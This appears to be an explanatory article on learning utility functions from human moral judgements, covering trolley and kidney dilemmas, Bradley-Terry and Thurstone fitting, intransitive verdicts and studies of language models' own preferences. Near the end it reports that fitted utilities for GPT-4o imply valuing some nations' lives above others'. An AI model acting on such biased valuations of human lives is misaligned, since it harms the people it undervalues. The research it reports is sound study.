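# Learning a utility function over possible futures from human moral judgements, and why its verdicts conflict across dilemmas

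## What does it mean to learn a utility function over futures from moral judgements?

Value learning is the attempt to give an AI system human values by having it learn them from evidence about people, instead of having programmers write them down. One proposal uses moral judgements as the evidence. Researchers describe hypothetical cases, ask people which option is right or better, and use the answers to fit a function that scores possible futures. The system then picks the actions whose expected results score highest.

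A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Despite the name, it doesn't have to measure pleasure, wealth or self-interest. For example, it could give its highest score to futures where people keep their promises.

An outcome can be a world state, meaning how things are at one time, or a history, meaning the whole course of events, including who did what. Moral judgements seem to depend on histories. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the trust game, an experiment from economics. One player gets $100 and may hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and passes it to a second player, who may return some or none. Suppose the first player hands back $50 and the second keeps all $150. Few people would object if a lottery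 had left the players with $50 and $150, but many object when the second player got there by keeping everything, even though the final balances are the same.

A moral judgement, or verdict, is a person's answer about which option in a described case is right, permissible or better. These words differ in meaning (two options can both be permissible while one is better), so a survey's wording affects what its answers are evidence of. A dilemma is a case in which choosing any option means giving up something the judge considers morally important.

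The best-known dilemmas are versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the trolley again threatens five workers, and the bystander is on a bridge above the track beside a heavily built stranger. Pushing the stranger off would stop the trolley but kill the stranger.

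The same number of people die in both cases, but people judge them differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, presented both cases and a third variant to respondents in ten languages. The order of acceptability was the same in every country, with the switch more acceptable than the footbridge.

### Why a maximiser needs one ranking

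A system that maximises utility assigns a number to each available action and takes the action with the highest number. Numbers have a single order, so whatever the system maximises must have one too. That order must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of outcomes, a utility function that matches a person's preferences exists exactly when those preferences meet both conditions.

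A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between actions when each action's result is certain. Under risk, the scores must also show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one gamble has even chances of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the scores record only an order, we could change the 5 to a 10, and then the second gamble would look better, with an average of 5.

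In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a robot police officer that sees a hitman aim at a victim. Each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard scores these from 0 to 1, adding 0.4 for each step up in the victim's condition and 0.1 for each step up in the hitman's. For each action, the robot multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the products. On Hibbard's assumed probabilities, shooting comes to 0.764 and holding fire to 0.36, so the robot shoots. Hibbard made up the 0.4 and the 0.1 for the example, whereas value learning is supposed to supply such numbers from evidence.

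John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when such numbers exist. Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: as above, with lotteries in place of outcomes.
- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
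- Independence: if M is better than L, then M mixed with any third lottery K is better than L mixed with K in the same proportion.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, p₁u(A₁) + p₂u(A₂) + … , where pᵢ is the chance of outcome Aᵢ. The mathematics is not in dispute, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, produced a version that the proof checker Lean verifies. But moral verdicts may not obey the axioms. For example, someone who thinks that no chance of killing an innocent person, however tiny, is worth running to cure a headache violates continuity.

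Hibbard argues that the four axioms are not equally important for a machine. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, it may have no way to decide between two actions, and if they are circular, it may rank no action above the rest. If they violate continuity or independence, its choices can shift in odd ways as probabilities change, but it can still choose an action.

Under the theorem, preferences fix utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must be 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences. This is a problem for pooling the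 values of many people, because two travellers could give identical answers to every such question, and so be assigned the same utilities, even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### Where the proposal came from

Daniel Dewey proposed value learners in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey was worried about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward signal, because that signal can differ from what people want. Dewey's agent starts with a pool of candidate utility functions U and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities as its interaction history h grows, and rates a future by the weighted average over the pool, the sum of P(U | h) × U(h). Somebody has to specify what counts as evidence for one candidate over another. Dewey left this open, and moral judgements are one possible kind of evidence.

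In a book written a few years later, Hibbard works out what the utility function should range over. An agent knows about the world only through its own actions and observations, so Hibbard takes the outcomes to be interaction histories, sequences of the form (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where each a is an action and each o the observation that followed. The advantage is that a utility function over these histories can represent any ethical system that ranks them completely and transitively. However, the histories can omit morally relevant events, since a promise that somebody breaks out of the agent's sight may leave no trace in them. To assign utilities, Hibbard would have the system learn a detailed model of human society, ask each modelled person to score possible futures between 0 and 1, and average the scores. The modelled people are people as they are now, so the system gains nothing by making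 future people easier to please. More recently, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner, to a wider class of utility functions over interaction histories.

The name "ambitious value learning" comes from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (Christiano, 2015), which contrasts two kinds of learner. A narrow learner picks up the goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious one learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Christiano noted that the ambitious version needs answers in areas where people often answer simple questions inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and doubted that a unified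 notion of "what I want" exists in many of these areas.

Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defined the idea more precisely as learning an explicit utility function, which may depend on history, from human behaviour and having the AI maximise it. Shah treated this as an answer in principle, allowing unlimited computing power and data, including observations of a person placed in simulated worlds with false memories. An exchange in the comments addressed the common objection that people contradict themselves and so have no true utility function. The reply was that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. That works if the ranking exists, which is the main uncertainty in the proposal to learn from moral judgements.

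Conitzer and colleagues proposed describing each dilemma by its morally relevant features, asking people for verdicts, and training a model on the labelled cases so that it can judge new ones. For a kidney transplant, the features might be the probability of rejection and the urgency of the patient's need. Their model classifies actions as right or wrong, or estimates how wrong they are, but it does not score futures. Later studies came closer to that by asking people to choose between two options and fitting a utility score that reproduces the choices. They usually use a Bradley-Terry model, in which the option with higher utility is more likely to be chosen as the gap in utility grows. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list work of this kind on trolley cases, kidney allocation and the distribution of food among food banks. They also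 identify two assumptions behind it: that comparisons within single cases reveal everything a person wants from a decision rule, and that the person can always give a decisive answer.

### Judgements and behaviour

Most of the theory of value learning has focused on behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique, a program infers what a person wants from what they do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that this assumes people act effectively to get what they want, which they often don't. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites an experiment in which small children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, though they understand the rule. A program that inferred their preferences from this behaviour would conclude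 that they like having fewer treats. Sotala also gives the example of a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it.

Judgements about cases avoid some of these problems. A researcher can ask the addict which life would be better, and can ask about futures that nobody has lived through, where there is no behaviour to observe. Verdicts about strangers on a trolley track also reflect the respondent's own interests less than most behaviour does.

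Moral judgements bring their own difficulties. Nobody has to live with the consequences of a hypothetical answer, and the researcher decides which facts go into the description. The learner also still needs a theory of how people err. One proposal in the discussion under Shah's post is to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go, which amounts to assuming that people may be mistaken in everything except that. Learning from moral verdicts requires the same kind of assumption about a different set of answers.

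Choices and judgements also differ in completeness. If preference just means choice, as some economists hold, preferences are automatically complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, a person may have no such judgement about some pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of a friend. If a survey requires an answer, the data will look complete even if the person's view is not.

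### Three verdicts that form a cycle

Transitivity can fail even when every answer is sincere and decisive. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and three patients. Ada is 30 and has waited one year, Ben is 40 and has waited two, and Carl is 50 and has waited three. A judge believes that younger patients have more life to gain and that a long wait gives a patient a claim. The judge also thinks a ten-year age gap is too small to matter much, but a twenty-year gap matters a lot.

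The judge picks Ben over Ada because Ben has waited longer and is not much older. The judge picks Carl over Ben for the same reason, but picks Ada over Carl, who is twenty years older than Ada.

Each verdict has a decent reason behind it, and no two of them conflict, but no utility function can match all three. It would need u(Ben) > u(Ada), u(Carl) > u(Ben) and u(Ada) > u(Carl), which together make u(Ada) greater than itself. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 for Ada, Ben and Carl match the two verdicts about waiting but not the one between Ada and Carl. The judge's verdicts form a cycle, so they lack self-consistency, the property that all of them could come from one ranking of the outcomes. A survey that asked about only two of the pairs would not reveal the cycle.

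Philosophers disagree about whether the judge has made a mistake. Larry Temkin has argued that we have no reason to expect transitivity when different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means, and that the value of a fully described option does not depend on the alternatives. On Broome's view the judge must give up a verdict or describe the outcomes more finely, so that "Carl gets the kidney ahead of Ben" and "Carl gets the kidney ahead of someone twenty years younger" become separate outcomes with separate scores. Finer descriptions remove the cycle, but they also let a learner generalize less from one case to the next.

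The hospital still has one kidney, and all three patients are on the list. If a system copied the judge pair by pair, every patient would lose to one of the others, so the system would have no best choice. A system with a single score for each outcome would choose a patient, but it would contradict the judge on at least one pair.

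## How is the function fitted to people's answers?

To give every outcome a single score, researchers describe some cases, turn each description into numbers, and ask people to compare the cases. They then fit a utility function that reproduces the answers as well as possible, and apply it to futures that nobody has judged.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a question from a kidney study. The participant picks which of two patients should get the one available kidney. Patient A would work 10 hours a week after the transplant, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B would work 30 hours, has no dependents and has waited one year. Either would gain 25 years of life. The fitting program represents each patient as a list of four numbers and the answer as a 1 or a 0.

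A much larger set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million responses. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) describe sessions of 13 dilemmas, built from twenty characters who differ in age, gender, fitness, social status and species. The paper represents each outcome as a list of 24 counts. For example, the count for old men is 2 if the outcome involves two old men, and the count for the red light is 3 if it involves three pedestrians crossing on a red light.

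Choosing the features is already a moral decision. The Moral Machine's scenarios leave out race and ethnicity, so a function fitted to them cannot pick up racial bias. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) object in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that the result is neither an accurate picture of a culture's values nor ethically justified, because the designers removed one prejudice without examining the other preferences.

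Researchers can also skip the feature list. If the cases are written scenarios, like those in the ETHICS dataset, a language model can turn the text into numbers and a neural network can turn those into a utility. Developers train the reward models behind chatbots in much the same way, from people's choices between two responses to a prompt. The drawback is that nobody can look at the network and see which considerations affect the utility, or by how much.

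### Why not simply sort the outcomes?

The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains a method for finding a utility function. We list all the outcomes and sort them from worst to best by asking the person to compare pairs. We then set the worst at 0 and the best at 1, and use lotteries to place the others in between, as with the holiday destinations.

Nobody can list all possible futures, and sorting even a short list by comparing pairs is slow. A thousand outcomes take at least roughly 8,500 comparisons, and a hundred thousand take about 1.5 million. The answers also have to be right, because an efficient sorting method compares each pair at most once, so a single wrong answer can leave an outcome far from its proper place.

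If each lottery question halves the range in which a utility can lie, it takes seven questions to find that utility to within 1%, so the lotteries add about 7,000 questions for the thousand outcomes. These questions are also hard to answer. For example, a person might have to say what chance of five deaths, with no deaths otherwise, is exactly as bad as one death for certain.

Researchers usually ask people to compare options rather than rate them. Ratings would be quicker, but Tsukida and Gupta (2011) point out in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that a 3 from one person may not mean the same as a 3 from another, and that it is hard to say how bad something must be to get a 1. Researchers still treat the answers to comparisons as noisy.

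### Utilities from noisy comparisons

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone worked out how to do this in 1927. Suppose option A has a true utility u(A), but each time a person considers it, its apparent value is u(A) plus a random error. The same goes for B, and the person chooses whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors are Gaussian (the bell curve), the difference between the two apparent values is Gaussian too, with a mean of u(A) − u(B). The person chooses A whenever this difference is above zero, so

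P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference. In Thurstone's simplest version, all errors are independent and equally large, and we can choose the unit of utility so that s is 1.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces Φ with the logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

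The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same assumptions, except that the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a Gaussian one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first used the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many other ways to derive the Bradley-Terry model. One of them assumes nothing about errors, only that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If we then choose any option as a reference and define each option's utility as its log-odds against that reference, the log-odds between any two options equal the difference between their utilities, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

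To fit the model, a program looks for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. For a single answer, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(u(chosen) − u(rejected)))).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen option is ahead by 2, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if the chosen option is behind by 2. The program adds up the losses over all answers and adjusts the utilities to reduce the total. Each answer pushes the chosen option up and the rejected one down, in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite answer. That probability is 0.12 when the chosen option is ahead by 2 and 0.88 when it is behind by 2, so surprising answers have the most influence.

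When the fitting loss is at its minimum, the model predicts that people will choose each option as many times as they actually did. The fitted utilities depend only on these totals, so if three answers form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), reversing all three would leave the utilities unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people compare patients A and B, and 73 choose A. Another 100 compare B and C, and 73 choose B. The odds are 73 to 27 in both cases, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.0. So A's utility is about 1.0 higher than B's, and B's is about 1.0 higher than C's. If we set u(C) to 0, then u(B) is about 1 and u(A) is about 2.

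Nobody has compared A with C, but the model gives a gap of 2.0 between them. The odds are therefore 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, so it predicts that about 88% of people would choose A. Thurstone's version gives a gap of 0.61 for each compared pair and predicts 89%. The two models are usually this close. According to Tsukida and Gupta, the main difference is that the logistic curve has fatter tails, so it gives slightly larger gaps when nearly everyone agrees.

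Now suppose researchers also ask 100 people about A and C, and only 60 choose A. No set of utilities fits all three results. The best Bradley-Terry fit has utility gaps of about 0.46 between A and B and between B and C. It predicts that 61% choose A over B, 61% choose B over C and 72% choose A over C, but the actual figures are 73%, 73% and 60%. The majority preferences are transitive, since most people chose A over B, B over C and A over C, so the model requires more than transitivity. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, it requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model has only 99 free numbers to match them.

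A fit can also fail if the answers are too few or too one-sided. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options, the model cannot place one group relative to the other. If an option wins every comparison, raising its utility always improves the fit, so the best value is infinite. This could easily happen with moral cases, since almost nobody would choose some of the options.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large utilities or a few imaginary answers, but the analyst's choice of penalty or answers then partly determines the gap between the utilities. For example, treating a result of 100 to 0 as 99.5 to 0.5 gives a gap of 5.3, while treating it as 99 to 1 gives 4.6. Tsukida and Gupta recommend using half a vote, as in the first case, but note that no value is best in general.

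### Utilities built from features

So far each option has its own utility, so the program can't estimate the utility of an option that nobody has judged. To cover new options, researchers make utility a function of an option's features. The simplest choice is a weighted sum of the features, u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the program fits the weights instead of the separate utilities.

For the two kidney patients above, suppose the weights are 0.02 for each weekly work hour, 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.3 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting. Compared with the other patient, patient A loses 0.4 on work hours, ties on life years, and gains 0.9 on dependents and 0.8 on waiting. A is ahead by 1.3, so the model predicts that this judge would choose A about 79% of the time. The same four weights give a prediction for any other pair of patients.

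Kim and colleagues reduced the Moral Machine's 24 counts to 18 more abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor", so that a verdict about one character is also evidence about others who share a feature. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) started with a weight for each character and added terms for moral principles, because people do more than add up the value of the lives on each side. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), one such term penalizes pedestrians who cross illegally, so the utility depends on what led to the outcome as well as on who survives.

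A weighted sum cannot represent some ordinary ways of judging, such as caring whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, or letting the importance of one feature depend on another. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a more flexible model to each of 55 participants in two kidney studies. The model transforms each feature with a curve learned from that person's answers, then adds up the results. For one participant, having one dependent rather than none mattered far more than having two rather than one, and the years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

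The flexible model was only slightly more accurate, predicting 90% of new answers in both studies, against 90% and 89% for a weighted sum. So a function can predict someone's choices well and still misdescribe how they reach them. The error may not matter for patients like those in the survey, but it could matter for very different cases, where the two models can disagree.

### Learning about a person and a group together

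One person rarely answers enough questions to determine 18 weights. A Moral Machine session, for example, provides 13 answers. Pooling everyone's answers gives enough data but ignores the differences between people.

Hierarchical Bayesian models are a compromise. In Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, the aim was to explain how children learn morality from a few observations. In their model, a person's utility combines their own welfare with other people's:

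Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ.

Here Rᵢ is the person's own welfare, γᵢ is how much they care about others in general, and αᵢⱼ is how much they care about person j. Each αᵢⱼ comes mostly from the weights the person puts on a few kinds of relationship, such as kin, members of the same group, people who have returned favours, and everyone, so a learner does not have to work out each one separately. Someone who sees that a neighbour puts a high weight on kin can guess how the neighbour will treat a cousin, even without having seen the two together.

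The model then treats each person's weights as a draw from a bell curve around their group's average. The learner estimates the individual weights and the group average at the same time. In a simulated society of 20 people, a learner that mostly observed its own family and group soon had good estimates of their weights, but its estimates for outsiders remained very uncertain.

A simplified calculation with one weight shows how the group's average is combined with a member's own answers. Suppose the group's average weight on youth is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between members, and one member's eight answers suggest a weight of 2, with a standard error of 1. The best estimate averages the two numbers in proportion to their precision (one over the variance), which is 4 for the group and 1 for the answers. This gives 0.8, much closer to the group's average than to the member's answers.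 If the member gave eighty answers that also suggested a weight of 2, the estimate would be about 1.6. This method works well for typical members, but a person with unusual moral views has to give many more answers before the estimate mostly reflects those views.

Kim and colleagues tested the approach on data from the Moral Machine. They trained their model on the first eight answers from each respondent and predicted the other five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. Its accuracy rose as they added respondents, and it outperformed models that gave everyone the same weights and a model that learned about each person only from their own answers. They also found that 1,727 American respondents took longer to decide when the model put the probability of swerving near 50%, which suggests that the fitted utility gaps track how hard a decision feels.

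### Choosing the next question

Another way to manage with few answers is to ask better questions through active learning, in which the program uses the answers so far to pick the next comparison. Keswani and colleagues studied two methods. One picks the pair that is closest to a tie under the current fitted function. The other, a Bayesian method, takes many functions that fit the answers so far and looks for a pair on which they give confident but conflicting predictions.

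For example, suppose two functions are equally plausible. For one pair of patients, both give a 50% chance that the respondent chooses the first patient, so the answer is unpredictable but would not help tell the functions apart. For another pair, one function gives 90% and the other gives 10%. The answer would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average about which function is right, so the Bayesian method would select this pair.

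This method works if the person has stable values of the kind the program is designed to fit. Keswani and colleagues simulated people without such values. Most had weighted-sum utilities with random weights. They answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers tested the fitted function on 1,000 new ones. The baseline program picked its questions at random.

In one set of simulations, people changed their values partway through, for example by dropping all features but one or switching to new weights. Before the change, both active methods did better than random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method usually regained its lead within 10 to 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Both had selected their earlier questions to refine an estimate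 of values the person no longer held.

The benefit of active learning also shrank when the program fitted the wrong kind of function. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as rules based on whether a patient is over 50, while the program fitted a weighted sum. Active learning was then no more accurate than random questions when there were few features, and only slightly more accurate when there were many. Random errors in the answers did less harm, and the Bayesian method kept its advantage. But that advantage mostly disappeared if the weights varied from one question to the next. These results come from simulated people whose values changed once, abruptly. Real changes may be more gradual, and a program could allow for them by giving old answers less weight.

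Letting people say they are undecided may help more. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where a person has little reason to choose either option, from conflict, where they have strong reasons for both. Someone might be indifferent about whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but in conflict when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two sides, which is about zero in both cases, so it predicts a coin toss for each. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, programs that could record indecision often needed far fewer questions to learn a person's priorities.

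### From fitted scores to new futures

To use the function, a system describes each action's possible results with the same features and compares the actions' expected utilities. The scores must meet stricter requirements for this than for reproducing people's choices.

The zero point is again arbitrary. Participants in the kidney studies always had to give the kidney to someone, so their answers cannot show whether giving it to the lowest-scoring patient is better than leaving it unused.

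The unit of utility is a bigger problem. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem it comes from choices between gambles, but in the Bradley-Terry model it comes from noise in people's answers. A gap of 1 means that people choose the better option 73% of the time. The model measures how reliably people choose one option over the other, not how much is at stake, so it would assign a large gap both between saving 1,001 people and saving 1,000, and between saving one person and saving nobody, because almost everyone would choose to save the extra person in each case. If the 73% pools many people's answers, it may not measure anyone's hesitation, since 73 out of 100 people could be certain of one answer and the other 27 certain of the opposite.

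Even the choice between the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models can change a system's decision. Suppose 73% of people choose A over B, and 99.9% choose B over C. Both models can match these figures exactly, so the answers don't favour either model. Suppose the system must then choose between B for certain and a gamble with an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of C. If C has a utility of 0 and A has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.85. B has a utility of 0.87 under Bradley-Terry, so the system chooses B, but only 0.83 under Thurstone, so it chooses the gamble.

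The function may also have to score futures very different from the cases in the survey. If those cases involve one to five people, it may be impossible to tell from the answers whether the value of lives rises in proportion to their number or more slowly. But that difference can change the choice between saving a million people for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving three million.

Researchers already apply fitted functions to some cases beyond the original ones. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries. One of its experiments applies these models to 10,000 artificial dilemmas whose features are random numbers between −1 and 1.

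Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons within single cases cannot reveal some values, however many questions people answer. Their example is someone who wants a rule to spread harm fairly between groups. That person may have no view about whether a trolley should hit one man or one woman, but would object to a rule that always hit the man.

Finally, people who judge an action to be right may not be judging its outcome to be better. Keswani and colleagues say that their utility functions rank actions, and that using them does not commit anyone to judging actions by their consequences. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue that a fitted utility measures what people prefer, which may reflect prejudice as easily as justice, and that no collection of such facts shows what a machine ought to do. They point out that most people cheat a little, though this is more of a problem for learning from behaviour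 than from judgements, since people who cheat can still judge it to be wrong. But they also mention societies that condoned slavery, where people's judgements would have been wrong too.

In the kidney studies, some participants think a criminal record should count against a patient. They may mean that the patient has a weaker claim to the kidney, or that the world is better if someone else survives. These are different judgements, but both lead to the same answer in the survey and the same negative weight in the function. A system that ranks futures by that function acts on the second judgement, and would apply it to choices that have nothing to do with kidneys.

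## How well do the learned functions work, and where do they contradict themselves?

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, tested learned utilities on everyday situations instead of dilemmas about trolleys and kidneys. Their dataset, ETHICS, has over 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, commonsense morality and utilitarianism. For the utilitarian part, paid workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, which gave about 23,000 pairs. For example, biting into a sour apple ranks above biting into a capsule of laundry detergent. The labels therefore measure how good a situation is for the person in it, not whether an act is right.

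Seven other workers checked each ranking, and the researchers kept a set of scenarios only if a majority agreed with every comparison between neighbours. They trained several language models of the time to give each scenario a number, using the same loss as the Bradley-Terry model. The best one, ALBERT-xxlarge, ordered 81.9% of new pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. It scored 67.4% on a harder test set of examples that two smaller models tended to get wrong. Some of the other models did worse than guessing on the harder set, which suggests they relied on superficial cues in the wording.

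### Absurd utilities

The researchers also published some of the utilities that one of the models, RoBERTa-large, gave to scenarios they made up:

| Scenario | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| My cup is half full | 0.2 |
| My cup is half empty | −1.7 |
| I won $100,000 | 15.2 |
| I won $101,000 | 14.9 |
| I won $101,101 | 11.5 |
| I saved 1,000 lives today | 8.8 |
| I saved 1,000,000 lives today | 9.338 |
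| I saw a starving child in Nigeria | −10.9 |
| I saw lots of starving people in Nigeria | −7.8 |

The model also gave a higher utility to everyone on Earth dying than to the narrator getting into a severe car accident.

Each sentence gets one number, so these utilities can't form a cycle. But the resulting ranking contradicts things nearly everyone accepts, such as that more money is better than less.

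A half-full cup and a half-empty cup are the same state of the world, but the network scores the wording used to describe it. One scenario in every training pair was labelled as better, so no two scenarios were labelled as equally good, and nothing in the loss trains the network to give two descriptions of the same state the same score. The word "empty" probably appears more often in unpleasant scenarios, which may be why the scores differ. People's verdicts also shift with wording, but a person who notices that the cups are the same can correct the mistake.

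If we read the prize utilities as Bradley-Terry scores, they imply that 57% of people would find winning $100,000 more pleasant than winning $101,000, and 98% would find it more pleasant than winning $101,101. Training only rewarded the network for scoring the better scenario higher in the pairs that workers wrote, so it never required utility to rise with money. Few workers would bother to compare $100,000 with $101,000, and if no pair in the data makes such a comparison, the network can give an unusual number almost any score without increasing its loss.

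The error about everyone dying has a similar cause. Workers compared scenarios in small sets, and in some sets the scenarios shared a first sentence. Such a set might show which of two car journeys is worse, but not how a car accident compares with the end of humanity, so the network has to extrapolate from the words. Workers also judged how pleasant each scenario was for the person in it, so the data are skewed towards sentences about what happened to "me". If everyone is dead, it is unclear whose experience a worker should consider.

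For a system that maximises utility, the problem is worse than an 18% error rate suggests, because the system looks for the highest-scoring future it can reach, and the function will tend to overrate the futures it scores highest.

### Why clear cases say little about dilemmas

ETHICS leaves out dilemmas because the researchers wanted widely accepted labels. But clear cases mostly show which considerations count for or against an outcome, not how much each one counts.

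Suppose every training pair differs in just one respect, such as whether somebody dies or whether somebody breaks a promise. A function that gives a death a weight of −10 and a broken promise a weight of −1 would get every pair right, and so would one with the weights swapped, but the two would disagree about whether to break a promise to save a life. Real pairs are less simple, but we would still learn most about the weights from pairs where strong considerations conflict. Workers are most likely to disagree about these pairs, and the filter is most likely to remove them.

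Hendrycks and colleagues tried one trolley case, with a train heading for three people and a lever that would divert it towards one. RoBERTa-large scored pulling the lever higher (−4.6) than leaving it (−7.9), which agrees with the utilitarian answer. It is hard to conclude much from a single pair, especially since the training labels were about pleasantness, not who should die.

They also checked whether models could recognise contentious cases, using posts from a web forum whose users had split over whether the writer was in the wrong. A model that can recognise such cases should usually be less certain about a contentious case than about a clear one. When the two kinds were compared in pairs, models were less certain about the contentious case only 56% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%. A system built on these models would often have been confident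 about cases on which people disagree.

### Utilities fitted to language models' own choices

Newer language models predict moral judgements much better. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the larger ones closely match people's pooled answers to the Moral Machine, but they almost always pick the same option in dilemmas that divide people. A Bradley-Terry function fitted to their choices would therefore rank most outcomes much as people do but exaggerate the differences in utility between them.

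Researchers have also begun to ask whether the models' own choices fit a utility function. In this work, "preferences" means patterns in a model's answers, not what people prefer. The results matter here because they show whether a system trained on huge amounts of human text and feedback ends up with one ranking of possible futures.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. They repeated each question several times in both orders and pooled the answers into a probability for each pair. Then they fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility and error variance.

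The better this utility model predicts the choices, the closer those choices are to a single ranking with noise. The fit improved steadily with the language models' capability, measured by a general knowledge test. For the largest models, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% if the choices were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

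A coherent ranking can still be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues compared human lives across countries by fitting curves of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. The curves for GPT-4o imply an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curves are logarithmic, multiplying the number of lives by ten always adds the same amount of utility, 2.3a, so a modest difference in b between two countries can produce a large exchange rate.

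Training a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. A language model simulated the assembly from US census profiles, so even this step involved no judgements from actual people.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. It also reported a gap between these utilities and how the models behaved.

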